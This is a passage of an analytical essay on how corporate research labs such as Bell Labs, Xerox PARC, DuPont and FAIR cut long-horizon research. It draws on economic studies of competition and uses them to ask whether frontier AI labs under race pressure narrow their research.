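IBM cut research mainly because competitors had taken its mainframe profits, but investors also wanted savings. Schrage, in *Heavy R&D Spending No Longer the Magic Route to Profitability*, joked in 1993 that Gerstner could sink IBM's share price by announcing more research. Lost profits do not explain why physics suffered most, because AT&T was also moving from physics and materials to software and services while its stock was doing very well. Physics Today took the similarity as a sign that both companies were reacting to something more fundamental than their own mistakes. Technology had changed what a computer or telephone company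 needed to know, and IBM's losses made its cuts deeper.

### Xerox PARC

In 1969 Xerox, which made its money from copiers, bought a computer manufacturer. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) reports that Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, told the chairman that a computer business needed a research laboratory. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) opened the next year. Xerox did not tie PARC's work to existing products, even loosely. Researchers formed their own groups, and a project went ahead if its founder could persuade enough colleagues to join.

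In 1973 researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory built the Alto, a personal computer that soon had overlapping windows on its screen. They also developed the laser printer and Ethernet, a way of linking computers in an office. Xerox failed to sell most of these inventions. Until 1976 it had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products, and that year it declined to mass-produce the Alto. It also refused to bid for an order of five laser printers because it might have lost $150,000 over the life of the contract. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) found that Xerox judged the technology of companies spun out of PARC in terms of its own business model, while the successful spin-offs developed quite different business models.

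Profits from the laser printer alone more than repaid the cost of Xerox PARC's first ten years, so a lack of returns does not explain why Xerox would have given up on the centre. Xerox missed its best-known opportunities in the 1970s, yet PARC still employed about 350 people in 1985. Many of the famous researchers left between 1980 and 1984, some out of frustration and others because they had finished what they came to do. They took PARC's ideas to Apple, Microsoft and new companies such as Adobe.

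Xerox made the large cuts at PARC when the company itself was losing money. In December 2001 it cut 40 of the centre's 265 jobs and announced that PARC, which cost it $70 million a year, would become a separate company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox to Spin Off Research Center*. Managers had spent 14 months talking to more than 40 possible partners without reaching a firm agreement. Xerox remained the owner and largest client of the new company, which also did research for others. In 2023 Xerox gave the centre, by then 144 people, to the nonprofit institute SRI International. WXXI News' *Xerox to donate PARC research facility to a nonprofit research institute* (2023) reports that Xerox kept most of the patents and said it wanted to concentrate on its print, digital and IT services.

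A shortage of money best explains what happened in 2001, and a narrower strategy best explains what happened in 2023. Xerox's failure to profit from its inventions probably mattered less directly. If it had built a large computer business on the Alto, it would have had another source of income when its copier business did badly, and more reason to keep paying for computer research.

### DuPont's central research

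DuPont's profits as a large chemical company funded its Central Research and Development group, which dated from the 1920s. The group's scientists invented nylon and Kevlar, and they could also pursue work with no obvious use. Charles Pedersen, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering molecules that can recognise one another, said DuPont had encouraged him even when his work seemed unlikely to have much practical effect. Scientific American's *DuPont Cutbacks Send a Chill through Delaware's Science Community* quotes him doubting that another company would have done the same.

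DuPont had just earned $3.5 billion on sales of $35 billion when it made its deepest cuts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DuPont Central R&D cuts*. But investors led by the hedge fund manager Nelson Peltz were pressing the company to reduce its overheads. In December 2015 DuPont agreed to merge with Dow Chemical, and the two planned to divide the combined business into three more specialised companies.

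The number of scientists in DuPont's central research fell from 400 in 2013 to about 250 at the end of 2015, partly because the company moved an industrial biology group into the business that used its results. In January 2016 DuPont laid off more than half of the remaining scientists, according to employees quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Death of DuPont* (2016). Fewer than 30% moved to business units, and fewer than 20% stayed in a smaller, renamed group. DuPont called these accounts speculation. BioSpace's *DuPont Lays Off 200 Researchers as Two R&D Divisions Get Gutted* reports that the company itself indicated a figure of 200. Other reports describe 200 as about half of the staff, so they must be using a larger starting number. All the reports put the layoffs at around half of the staff or more.

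DuPont stopped laboratory work and told scientists to label their chemicals, and those who were leaving to mark theirs for disposal. Andy Lubin, who led Delaware's response, said that about 450 of the 600 to 700 researchers and technical workers DuPont had laid off across the state found jobs nearby. He guessed that another 50 to 75 were starting companies, often with DuPont's patents and laboratory space. The workers therefore fared better than their research, because a chemist who takes a job in financial services, as some might have done, still has a career, but her old project probably ends.

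Investor pressure and the merger explain these cuts better than a race does. DuPont was merging with one of its largest competitors, so it could expect less competition. Nelson's case for basic research in diversified firms would also apply less after the planned split, because each of the three new companies would have fewer lines of business. DuPont said it was redesigning central research to start "new, transformational science-based ventures", but it left few scientists in the group to do so.

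### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley

Microsoft opened its Silicon Valley laboratory in August 2001 as part of a research division that eventually had 12 laboratories around the world. Its researchers studied privacy, the theory of computing, and how large numbers of computers can work together reliably. They did early work on differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing facts about individuals. Bailis (2014), in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, praises Dryad, a system for spreading calculations across many machines. Leslie Lamport, who worked at the lab, won the 2013 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

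In July 2014 Microsoft's new chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced 18,000 job cuts and a strategy built on mobile devices and cloud computing. On 18 September researchers at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley learned that their laboratory would close the next day, according to CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR's Letter* (2014). Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) counted 50 researchers there, 15 of them theorists, while CRN's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100 More Employees* gives a figure of more than 75, citing Microsoft's website. Microsoft Research still had over 1,000 people after the closure, so it lost roughly 5–7% of its staff.

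About 30 computer scientists from leading universities protested in an open letter. They pointed out that universities hire on an annual cycle, so a researcher who lost her job in September might have to wait a year for an academic post. They also said they could no longer recommend Microsoft as highly to their students. Welsh (2014) thought the letter was far too gloomy about careers in industry, as he wrote in *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*.

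Harry Shum, who was in charge of research at Microsoft, wrote in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every part of the company had to share the job cuts and that its commitment to fundamental research had not changed. The new strategy explains the cuts, but not why this laboratory closed. Much of the laboratory's work was on distributed computing, which a cloud company depends on, so Microsoft would have had good reason to keep many of its researchers if it had been moving them towards its most urgent competition. A company-wide reorganisation is the best explanation, although competition in mobile phones probably helped to prompt it.

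### When long-horizon research survived

At AT&T and IBM, competition reduced long-horizon research over many years by taking away secure profits and changing what the companies wanted to know. None of the five companies appears to have cut research because a rival was about to reach the next product first. Lucent came closest, giving its "breakthrough" projects three times the usual staff and trying to halve the three years it normally took to reach the market, but it still let Tyson spend his time mapping dark matter. These histories are therefore better evidence about who will pay for long-horizon research than about what happens when labs are months apart.

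The companies that ran the earlier industrial laboratories funded research most generously when they had income that rivals could not quickly take. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have similar support because their parent companies earn most of their money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on customers who can switch to another model. Anthropic's large reserves could pay for much research, but they are not permanent income, and a booming market can decline quickly, as it did for Lucent's researchers.

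Secure income did not protect laboratories when the owners wanted something else. DuPont was profitable when it broke up its central laboratory, and Meta cut jobs at its FAIR research laboratory in 2025 despite its advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors at most a reason to resist such pressure from owners.

Research also survived better when the company could use the results widely. Frontier labs resemble the old AT&T in this respect, because a better training method can improve a model sold to customers in almost every industry, much as a better switch improved the whole telephone network. But this favours only long-horizon research that would improve the model. A theory of how goal-directed agents behave is more like Tyson's research on dark matter, which had no obvious commercial use. Tyson could defend his work partly because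 the image-processing software he wrote for it also helped Lucent find faults in its chips. AI researchers may be able to defend theirs in the same way, since experiments on distant questions often produce tools and data that product teams can use.

Who controlled the budget also mattered. John Seely Brown's *Assessing Corporate Research* (1995) describes how Xerox kept about a quarter of its research and development money in a central group while he was one of its research leaders. Brown argued that researchers need distance from the daily crises of making products, and warned against judging them by how pleased the business divisions were, because a division is unlikely to welcome an invention that will make its product obsolete. OpenAI's system of computing credits is more centralized than AT&T's ratings from business units, but the executives who award the credits are also responsible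 for the next release, so researchers do not have the distance Brown wanted. They may still find an advocate, as IBM's researchers did in McGroddy, if someone senior is willing to argue for work that will not be ready for that release.

Researchers at the older laboratories could often continue their work after a closure. A physicist could join a university, sometimes with the machine she had been using, and PARC's engineers could build products at a start-up. AI researchers are at least as much in demand, and many could easily find another job or raise money for a company. But a researcher can't take tens of thousands of chips with her, and few universities could supply them. If a frontier lab drops an experiment that needs that many chips, only another frontier lab may be able to continue it.

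## What company data say about competition and corporate science

Bell Labs and Xerox PARC are famous partly because they were unusual, so their decline does not show that companies in general gave up science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, covers more than 4,000 companies listed on American stock exchanges between 1980 and 2006, all of which had at least one patent and had reported spending on research and development (R&D). The study uses counts of scientific papers to measure research and counts of patents to measure development. It found 452,297 papers with at least one author who worked for these companies.

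### Fewer papers, more patents

The average company that published research produced about 60% fewer papers at the end of the period than at the start, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. The fall was partly due to new companies that published little or nothing. But companies already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, by about a quarter per decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006. Its annual patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

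Most of the loss was in the more important work. The number of papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed.

Government data on companies' R&D spending show a milder change. Research fell from 28% of American companies' R&D spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009 because spending on development grew faster. Spending on research still grew slowly after inflation.

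### What investors and buyers would pay for

Companies might do less research because it has become more expensive or because it earns them less. Arora and colleagues separate these explanations by looking at the value of a company's existing research. That value should rise if new research becomes more expensive, because the existing research would cost more to replace, and fall if research earns less.

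They estimated how a company's stock-market value varied with its accumulated papers, adjusting for its patents, R&D spending and other assets. Among companies that were publishing by the early 1980s, each additional paper was associated with about $900,000 of extra market value in the first decade, but only about $295,000 by the end of the second. The value associated with patents showed no such decline. Investors presumably care about the expertise behind the papers, so these figures are not prices for individual papers.

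Managers who bought other companies also came to value scientific papers less. In nearly 27,000 acquisitions, companies with more papers sold for more until about 1997, but not afterwards, while patents kept their value. Scientists at the acquired companies published about a third less after takeovers between 1997 and 2004, but there was no such drop after earlier takeovers.

The life sciences were a partial exception. Drug companies published more papers over the period, although fewer in leading journals, and the value of their research showed no statistically significant decline. One likely reason is that patents protect new drugs unusually well. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *When Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?* that companies do less follow-up research when a patent's protection weakens, which fits this explanation.

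### Did companies stop the research or only stop publishing it?

A company that wanted to keep secrets from rivals should mainly withhold applied papers, which are closest to its products. But when Arora and colleagues sorted journals into basic and applied ones in the 2015 version of the study, they found that papers fell in basic journals and showed no clear decline in applied ones. The acquisition prices also suggest that secrecy was not the main cause, because a buyer who planned to publish nothing would still pay for good scientists.

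Neither test is conclusive. A company can safely publish an applied result once it has patented it, so secrecy might not affect applied papers most. Rewards can also change what scientists write. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25–50% of the points in its reward system through patents, and patenting rose sharply. However, IBM's new rule mainly reduced minor technical disclosures, whereas the decline across companies was in important papers. The spending figures, which do not depend on what companies publish, also point to a real shift from research to development.

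Companies were still using recent science but producing less of it themselves. Their patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before, and the average age of the cited papers was about 10 years throughout the period.

### Foreign competition, narrower companies and outside inventions

The 2015 version also tests two possible causes, which the later version discusses without testing. The first is globalisation. Between 1998 and 2008, Chinese import penetration, the share of a market supplied by Chinese goods, rose from an average of 2% to 5%. Companies in the more exposed industries published less but patented more. Once Arora and colleagues adjusted for Chinese imports, the remaining downward trend in papers disappeared. Investors' valuation of research also fell in industries where Chinese imports had grown sharply, while it held steady elsewhere.

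This does not prove that imports caused the decline, because industries running out of radical ideas may be the easiest for foreign manufacturers to enter. Investors had also begun to value research less before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Arora and colleagues therefore treat China as one example of a broader increase in competition from lower-wage countries.

The other possible cause is that companies were concentrating on fewer lines of business. Companies that narrowed published less, and their papers lost value in the stock market, while other companies' papers did not. This supports Nelson's argument that a diversified company can use more of what its scientists discover. But the average company hardly narrowed. A standard index of how concentrated its sales were rose by only about 6.5% over the whole period. Narrowing therefore helps explain which companies cut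 science most, but probably not much of the overall decline.

Impatient shareholders are a less convincing explanation for the decline in publishing, because privately owned companies reduced their publishing at about the same rate as publicly traded ones in European data for 1997–2007.

Large companies could also buy more of their inventions from universities and start-ups. In a survey of American firms, 49% of those that had introduced new products said their most important one came from an outside source. Some research may therefore have moved elsewhere rather than ended. But if buyers will not pay for scientific expertise, a start-up has to stay in business until it has a patent or product to sell.

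### When rivals use a company's discoveries

The studies of imports measure competition for customers. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examines what companies do when competitors use their science. It covers 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015 and traces which patents cited them. A citation in the publishing company's own patent counts as internal use, and one in a competitor's patent counts as a spillover. Spillovers get more weight if the two companies sell similar products.

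Companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. In an earlier version of the paper (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020), one more citation from a rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more from the company itself with about 0.33 more. Publishing companies averaged 19 papers a year. A company could therefore tolerate a good deal of copying if it also used its own discoveries.

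A simple comparison could easily miss the effect of rivals' citations, because a promising field attracts a company and its rivals at the same time. Arora and colleagues therefore used R&D tax credits, which lead rivals to patent more without making the field more promising. The estimated effect then roughly doubled, but they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Companies now use their rivals' research much more. In 1990, a company's research was about as likely to be cited in its rivals' patents as in its own, but by 2015 citations from rivals were twice as likely, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). The 2020 version estimates that such changes could account for up to 40% of the fall in corporate papers since 1980. That is probably too high, because the calculation multiplies estimates meant for small changes by rises of 350% in rivals'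 citations and 150% in internal ones. Using the same estimates in the logarithmic form of the model gives only about 13% fewer papers.

How quickly rivals can copy research matters, as well as how much they copy. A former Bell Labs researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues recalled that Xerox had several years around 1950 to patent photocopying techniques while almost nobody else was interested. By contrast, when IBM scientists announced a new kind of superconductor in 1987, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks. A frontier lab has less reason to fund research if rivals can reproduce the results that quickly. But it can also continue the research and keep the results secret, which a study based on published papers cannot measure well.

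### Conflicting evidence on import competition

Economists disagree about whether foreign competition makes companies innovate more or less. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied companies in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. Those most exposed to Chinese imports increased their patenting, use of information technology and productivity. Bloom and colleagues used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization to separate the effect of imports from other changes in an industry. They attribute about 15% of Europe's technological upgrading to Chinese competition. About half of this came from changes within companies, and the rest from workers moving to more advanced ones.

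One explanation is that some workers and equipment are "trapped" in a company because they are hard to use elsewhere. When cheap imports make the old product unprofitable, the company gives up less by having these workers develop a new one.

In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for the United States. Between 1991 and 2007, each percentage-point rise in Chinese import penetration reduced a company's R&D spending by about 1%, and patents fell too. They measured the effect using China's exports to eight other rich countries, so that changes in American demand would not distort the result. Patents from universities and governments did not fall in the same technology areas, which suggests that those areas had not run out of ideas.

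Autor and colleagues found the negative effect of Chinese imports on patenting only after they adjusted for industry trends that predated the imports. American computer companies faced a surge of Chinese imports and also patented far more, but their patenting had taken off before the imports arrived. Chemical companies had few Chinese competitors, and their patenting was stagnant. Such trends may also explain why the 2015 study of corporate science found that patents rose with Chinese imports, which is a reason to be cautious about its result for papers too.

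The European finding on patents is also disputed. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, reported coding errors in an important check of that finding and found no statistically significant effect after correcting them. Their result makes the American evidence on patents stronger than the European evidence, but it does not settle what happened to technology and productivity.

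Even the American results are not clear evidence of crowding out. Sales, employment and investment fell roughly in proportion to R&D. An earlier version, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016), concludes that companies responded mainly by scaling back their global operations. They did less R&D because they had become smaller, and there is little sign that they moved money from research to something more urgent.

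### Why competition can raise innovation or lower it

Both results could be right if competition affects close rivals and stragglers differently. In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues published a model in which a company decides how hard to innovate by comparing its current profit with the profit it would earn if it succeeded. Competition can reduce either profit.

Suppose a market has two companies. If one is ahead, it earns 18 and the other earns 1. If they are level, each earns 12 when competition is mild and 2 when it is fierce.

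| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each company when level | 12 | 2 |
| What a level company gains by pulling ahead | 6 | 16 |
| What a lagging company gains by catching up | 11 | 1 |

Fierce competition gives evenly matched companies a stronger reason to innovate, because they earn so little if they stay even. Economists call this escaping competition. A lagging company has less reason to innovate, because catching up would take hard work and earn it almost nothing.

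Across a whole economy, this makes innovation rise and then fall as competition increases, in an upside-down U. When competition is mild, lagging companies soon catch up and then have little reason to pull ahead. Most industries are therefore level, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, some companies soon get ahead and those behind stop trying, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and further competition reduces innovation. The prediction is less clear for a company that is already ahead.

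Autor and colleagues suggest that the model may reconcile the American and European results, because other studies have found wider gaps between leading and lagging companies in American industries than in European ones. They also found that Chinese imports harmed innovation most at American companies that were already less productive and less profitable. This supports the model, although weak companies might have cut R&D simply because they were short of money.

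### Where frontier labs fit

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear to be roughly level. The ranges for their estimated compute overlap, and each has reason to fear that another will release a better model. They should therefore be on the rising side of the curve, where more competition leads to more innovation. The rapid growth of their research budgets is consistent with this, though a growing market and willing investors could also explain it. SpaceXAI has far less compute and may be closer to the lagging company, but compute is only a rough guide to how good a lab's models are.

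If a better model brings in customers for only a few months, pulling ahead is worth less than the example suggests. But a lab that expects its lead to compound has a much stronger reason to pull ahead.

The curve describes how much companies innovate, not what kind of innovation they choose. In the model, a company escapes competition by taking the next step before its rival. A frontier lab could respond by spending more on its next AI model and less on questions that would take ten years to answer, and it would still count as innovating more. The 2015 study found a similar pattern in industries exposed to competition from China, where patents rose while scientific papers fell.

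Chinese manufacturers competed largely on price, which makes them a poor match for rival frontier labs. Imports from other developed countries may be a closer comparison, because companies there are more likely to compete on technology. Bloom and colleagues found that those imports had no effect on innovation. American companies facing Chinese imports were also losing sales, whereas frontier labs have been growing. The American results would become more relevant if the labs' revenue or funding fell.

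The history of corporate science also gives some reason to expect frontier labs to keep doing research. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues studied companies that took up basic science in the 1920s and 1930s. They tended to be large companies in industries with few competitors, working on subjects where American universities lagged behind. Frontier labs are in a similar position because few universities have the chips for their experiments, so a lab that needs the results may have to do the work itself.

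None of the company data include how long researchers expected a project to take. Papers in basic research journals are the nearest substitute, but some basic questions take only a few months to answer, and some products take a decade to develop. Patents and R&D budgets are even weaker substitutes. The studies also end by 2015, before most of the growth in frontier labs, and mainly cover publicly listed companies.

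None of the studies measures safety work separately, either. If a car company moved half its crash-test engineers to work on a new engine, its R&D spending would stay the same and its patents might even rise.

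## How AI labs moved compute and staff to their main models

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta each concentrated compute and staff on their main language models while a rival's models were ahead. The sequence of events in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) suggests that the labs were partly reacting to one another. ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 led Google to declare a "code red", and a few months later it merged its two AI laboratories. In November 2025, the merged lab's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models, and OpenAI declared its own code red. The cases are therefore not independent, but the labs gave up different things, which makes it easier to tell what they were protecting.

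### OpenAI after Gemini 3

In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. Two months later, ten current and former employees told the Financial Times, in accounts carried by The Irish Times, that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused computing credits or given too few to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had also wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

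That year began long before Gemini 3 came out, so Gemini 3 may have sped up the shift but cannot have started it. Race pressure could still be the cause, because OpenAI already had strong competitors by then. But the timing fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that OpenAI put more into language models because its method was working, which a lab would have good reason to do even without rivals. One person familiar with OpenAI's research said the company was treating language models as an engineering problem, adding computing power and data and improving the algorithms, and was getting "really big gains".

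Former employees blamed the race. One said that spending so much money on it often requires a company "to do what you know best". This complaint is more about uncertainty than time. A lab under pressure may turn down a risky idea even if the results would arrive within months, because a disappointing release could lose it more customers and investors than a brilliant one would gain. Long-horizon research has two disadvantages in such a lab, since it is both slow and uncertain.

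Jerry Tworek had spent seven years at OpenAI and had led its work on models that reason through a problem before answering. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff to work on continual learning, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Given Tworek's record, executives are unlikely to have refused because they doubted his ability. Pachocki's stated objection was to Tworek's approach, and a chief scientist at any company has to turn down some good researchers. The refusal would be stronger evidence of race pressure if OpenAI had funded similar proposals when it was further ahead, but nobody has published a record of which proposals it accepted and rejected.

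Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, responded to the report by pointing to "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on long-horizon questions. He and the unhappy researchers could both be right. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100 equivalents. If 300 exploratory projects had 200 chips each, they would use 60,000, or about 7% of that half, and each team could still find 200 chips too few to test an idea at the scale of a current model. Chen also said that such research takes the majority of compute, which would require a much broader definition of long-horizon research.

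Ten people are a small sample of a company with thousands of employees, and someone who has just lost an argument over resources has more reason than most to talk to a reporter. However, OpenAI's later decisions support part of what they said. It closed the Sora app in March 2026, the same month that Fidji Simo warned staff about side quests. Sora competed with paid products, and an image generator isn't a long-term research project either. OpenAI therefore seems to have prioritized work that improved the language model, over both some long-term research and some commercial work that could have made money quickly.

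A shortage of money explains little of this, since OpenAI's fleet of chips grew about four and a half times in 2025. Pressure from investors may still have mattered, because the company has to earn enough revenue to justify a valuation of $500 billion. It would have to do that even without rivals, though it would probably have more time. Other departures had different causes. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 after suggesting that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. He might have had the same complaint if OpenAI had no competitors.

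### Google DeepMind's loss of independence

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and has reduced its independence in small steps since then. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report drawing on seven people with knowledge of the work on Gemini, describes the most recent steps. Google announced the earlier ones itself, including one in *The AI opportunity*.

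| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI laboratory |
| 2024 | The team that makes the Gemini app joins the merged lab |
| 2025 | Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, also becomes Google's chief AI architect, with the task of building Gemini into its products |
| April 2026 | Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urges hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster |
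| June and July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro, the new flagship model, misses two release dates |
| August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu takes charge of the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive; Demis Hassabis, who had run it, becomes chair |

When it announced the merger, Google said that one focused team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and that Hassabis would lead research for its next products. But for some time the lab kept a wider range of projects than its rivals. An earlier Reuters investigation found that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that could have brought in revenue or improved Google's position in the race. His allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business.

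By April 2026 Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. Over the following months Brin told key staff to commit fully to Gemini. He holds no executive title, but he has influence as a co-founder, and one of Cai's sources said he used it to move resources towards particular areas. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. Internal tests showed that it still trailed rival models in coding and other areas, and Google delayed it by two months.

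It is less clear which work lost resources. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff on 6 August that some teams would move from the lab to Google's corporate structure, but these teams were nontechnical, so the move did not directly reduce research. The greater risk was to staff whose leaders had just left. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, had both left, and three people told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those staff. Neither Cai nor Nolan names a long-horizon project that had lost its chips by then.

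Coding at Google lost out mainly to other work with a quick payoff, so too much breadth does not explain very well why Gemini fell behind. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to give coding enough priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Cai's sources blamed a shortage of chips, disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, and a bureaucracy that released models slowly. While Google raced against OpenAI, the rival it feared most in 2025, Anthropic gained ground in coding, which Google was not watching closely enough.

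DeepMind also competes for chips with Google's customers. Google rents chips to other companies through its cloud division, whose senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease their disputes with DeepMind over supply. He had been the division's main contact at the lab even before he moved from London to California in 2025. Researchers whose experiments are unrelated to Gemini therefore have to compete for chips with Gemini's developers, who in turn compete with paying customers.

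In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) gave different reasons for the August changes. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) approached. Pichai said the new arrangement would let Google speed up its work on models and shape the future of science. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Another spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's change of role and Dean's exit were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

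Some evidence supports Google's account. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. Five of Cai's sources agreed that he had overseen model development for more than a year. If so, the August announcement moved few resources by itself, but the person closest to Google's products had taken control of the models well before the public heard about it.

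Other explanations account for particular departures better than for the change of direction. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*, an article in The Verge, mentions conflicts over ethics as well as pressure to release products. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Anger about the contract could lead a researcher to resign, but it would not explain why Brin asked for better coding. Employees also told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for rivals that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when those companies did.

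A cash shortage is an even weaker explanation. In the summer of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported negative cash flow for the first time because of its spending on data centres and other equipment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). A company short of cash would cut that spending first, but Pichai was promising investors more of it.

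Google is the most useful of the three cases because it seemed to have less to lose. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis compares AI models, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without the best model. Google still moved in the same direction as OpenAI. Its executives may see more risk than Hill-Smith does, since a better chatbot could take customers from its search engine. Secure advertising income probably let DeepMind narrow its research more slowly, but executives still demanded that it do so.

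### Meta and the decline of FAIR

Yann LeCun founded Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013, and it became well known for work on computer vision and deep learning. It was never an ideal place to develop the company's main model. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that FAIR had not claimed to be pursuing superintelligence and that LeCun doubted large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. He had told Fortune (2025) in April that Meta's separate product group, GenAI, was an advantage because it left FAIR free to return to long-term research.

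He was answering former employees who thought FAIR had been "dying a slow death". Joelle Pineau, the lab's head, had just announced that she was leaving. Meta released its Llama 4 models the same month, and they did badly. By October they ranked in the 80s and 90s on a leaderboard where people compare models without knowing which is which, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025). The former employees were describing a slow decline only days after the release, so FAIR's troubles must have started before Llama 4 failed.

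The failure led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to change far more than the product group. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Meta reportedly offered some researchers $100 million for one year. Later that summer it divided the work among four groups, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. A small group called TBD Lab worked on large models, two others handled products and infrastructure, and FAIR was to develop ideas that could later help train larger models. FAIR's purpose therefore changed before it lost any jobs in the reorganisation, and projects that would never improve a large model became much harder to defend.

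On 22 October Wang announced about 600 job cuts across FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams. TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring (Nusca, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*). Just under 3,000 people remained in the whole organisation, so Meta had cut roughly one in six of its jobs there. Neither Buntz nor Nusca gives the number lost at FAIR, so we cannot tell whether research was cut more heavily than product work.

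Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". People familiar with the organisation had described it to CNBC as bloated, with FAIR and the product teams competing for computing resources. His reason is plausible and would explain the cut even at a company without rivals, but it does not explain why TBD Lab, which was building the main model, was the group that kept growing. TBD Lab may have been small enough to grow without becoming slow, but Meta still chose to expand it rather than another group.

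Race pressure explains the timing of Meta's cuts to FAIR better than scientific disagreement does. Llama 4's failure and Wang's arrival were both new in 2025. LeCun did not believe in the method Wang's new group was working on, and a manager who did would naturally give FAIR less, but Meta had known about LeCun's doubts for years and had funded him anyway. A lack of money is a weaker explanation, since Meta had promised $72 billion of AI investment for 2025.

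Meta then greatly increased its spending. In an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to spend $100 billion or $200 billion on AI without having seen the models. Its chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Once a company has committed that much, its executives will find it hard to lend many chips to people working on something else.

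Meta's total computing power is growing, so FAIR could have a very small share of the company's chips and still do experiments that few universities could afford. Meta's AI infrastructure has passed five gigawatts, and 1% of that would be 50 megawatts, a quarter of what OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2023.

FAIR still existed in late 2026, but its founder, LeCun, had left in November 2025 to start his own company. Rob Fergus, who had helped to found FAIR and returned in May 2025, was running FAIR, according to the reference site labindex. In June 2026 Meta appointed Dawn Song as vice-president of AI research. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) quotes her as wanting agents that are "economically valuable". That aim is quite different from the one LeCun described in April 2025, when he said FAIR was refocusing on an ambitious and long-term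 goal.

Meta's new models improved quickly. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark, released in April, the company's most credible model so far. By August, Meta ranked ahead of Google on Hill-Smith's index, even though Meta had shrunk its long-term laboratory and Google had the broadest research in the industry. The cuts at FAIR may have contributed nothing, since Meta had also bought a great many chips and hired expensive researchers. An executive who already wanted to concentrate on the main model could still use Meta's rise as an argument, though two companies are far too few to support it.

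### Coding, agents and automated AI research

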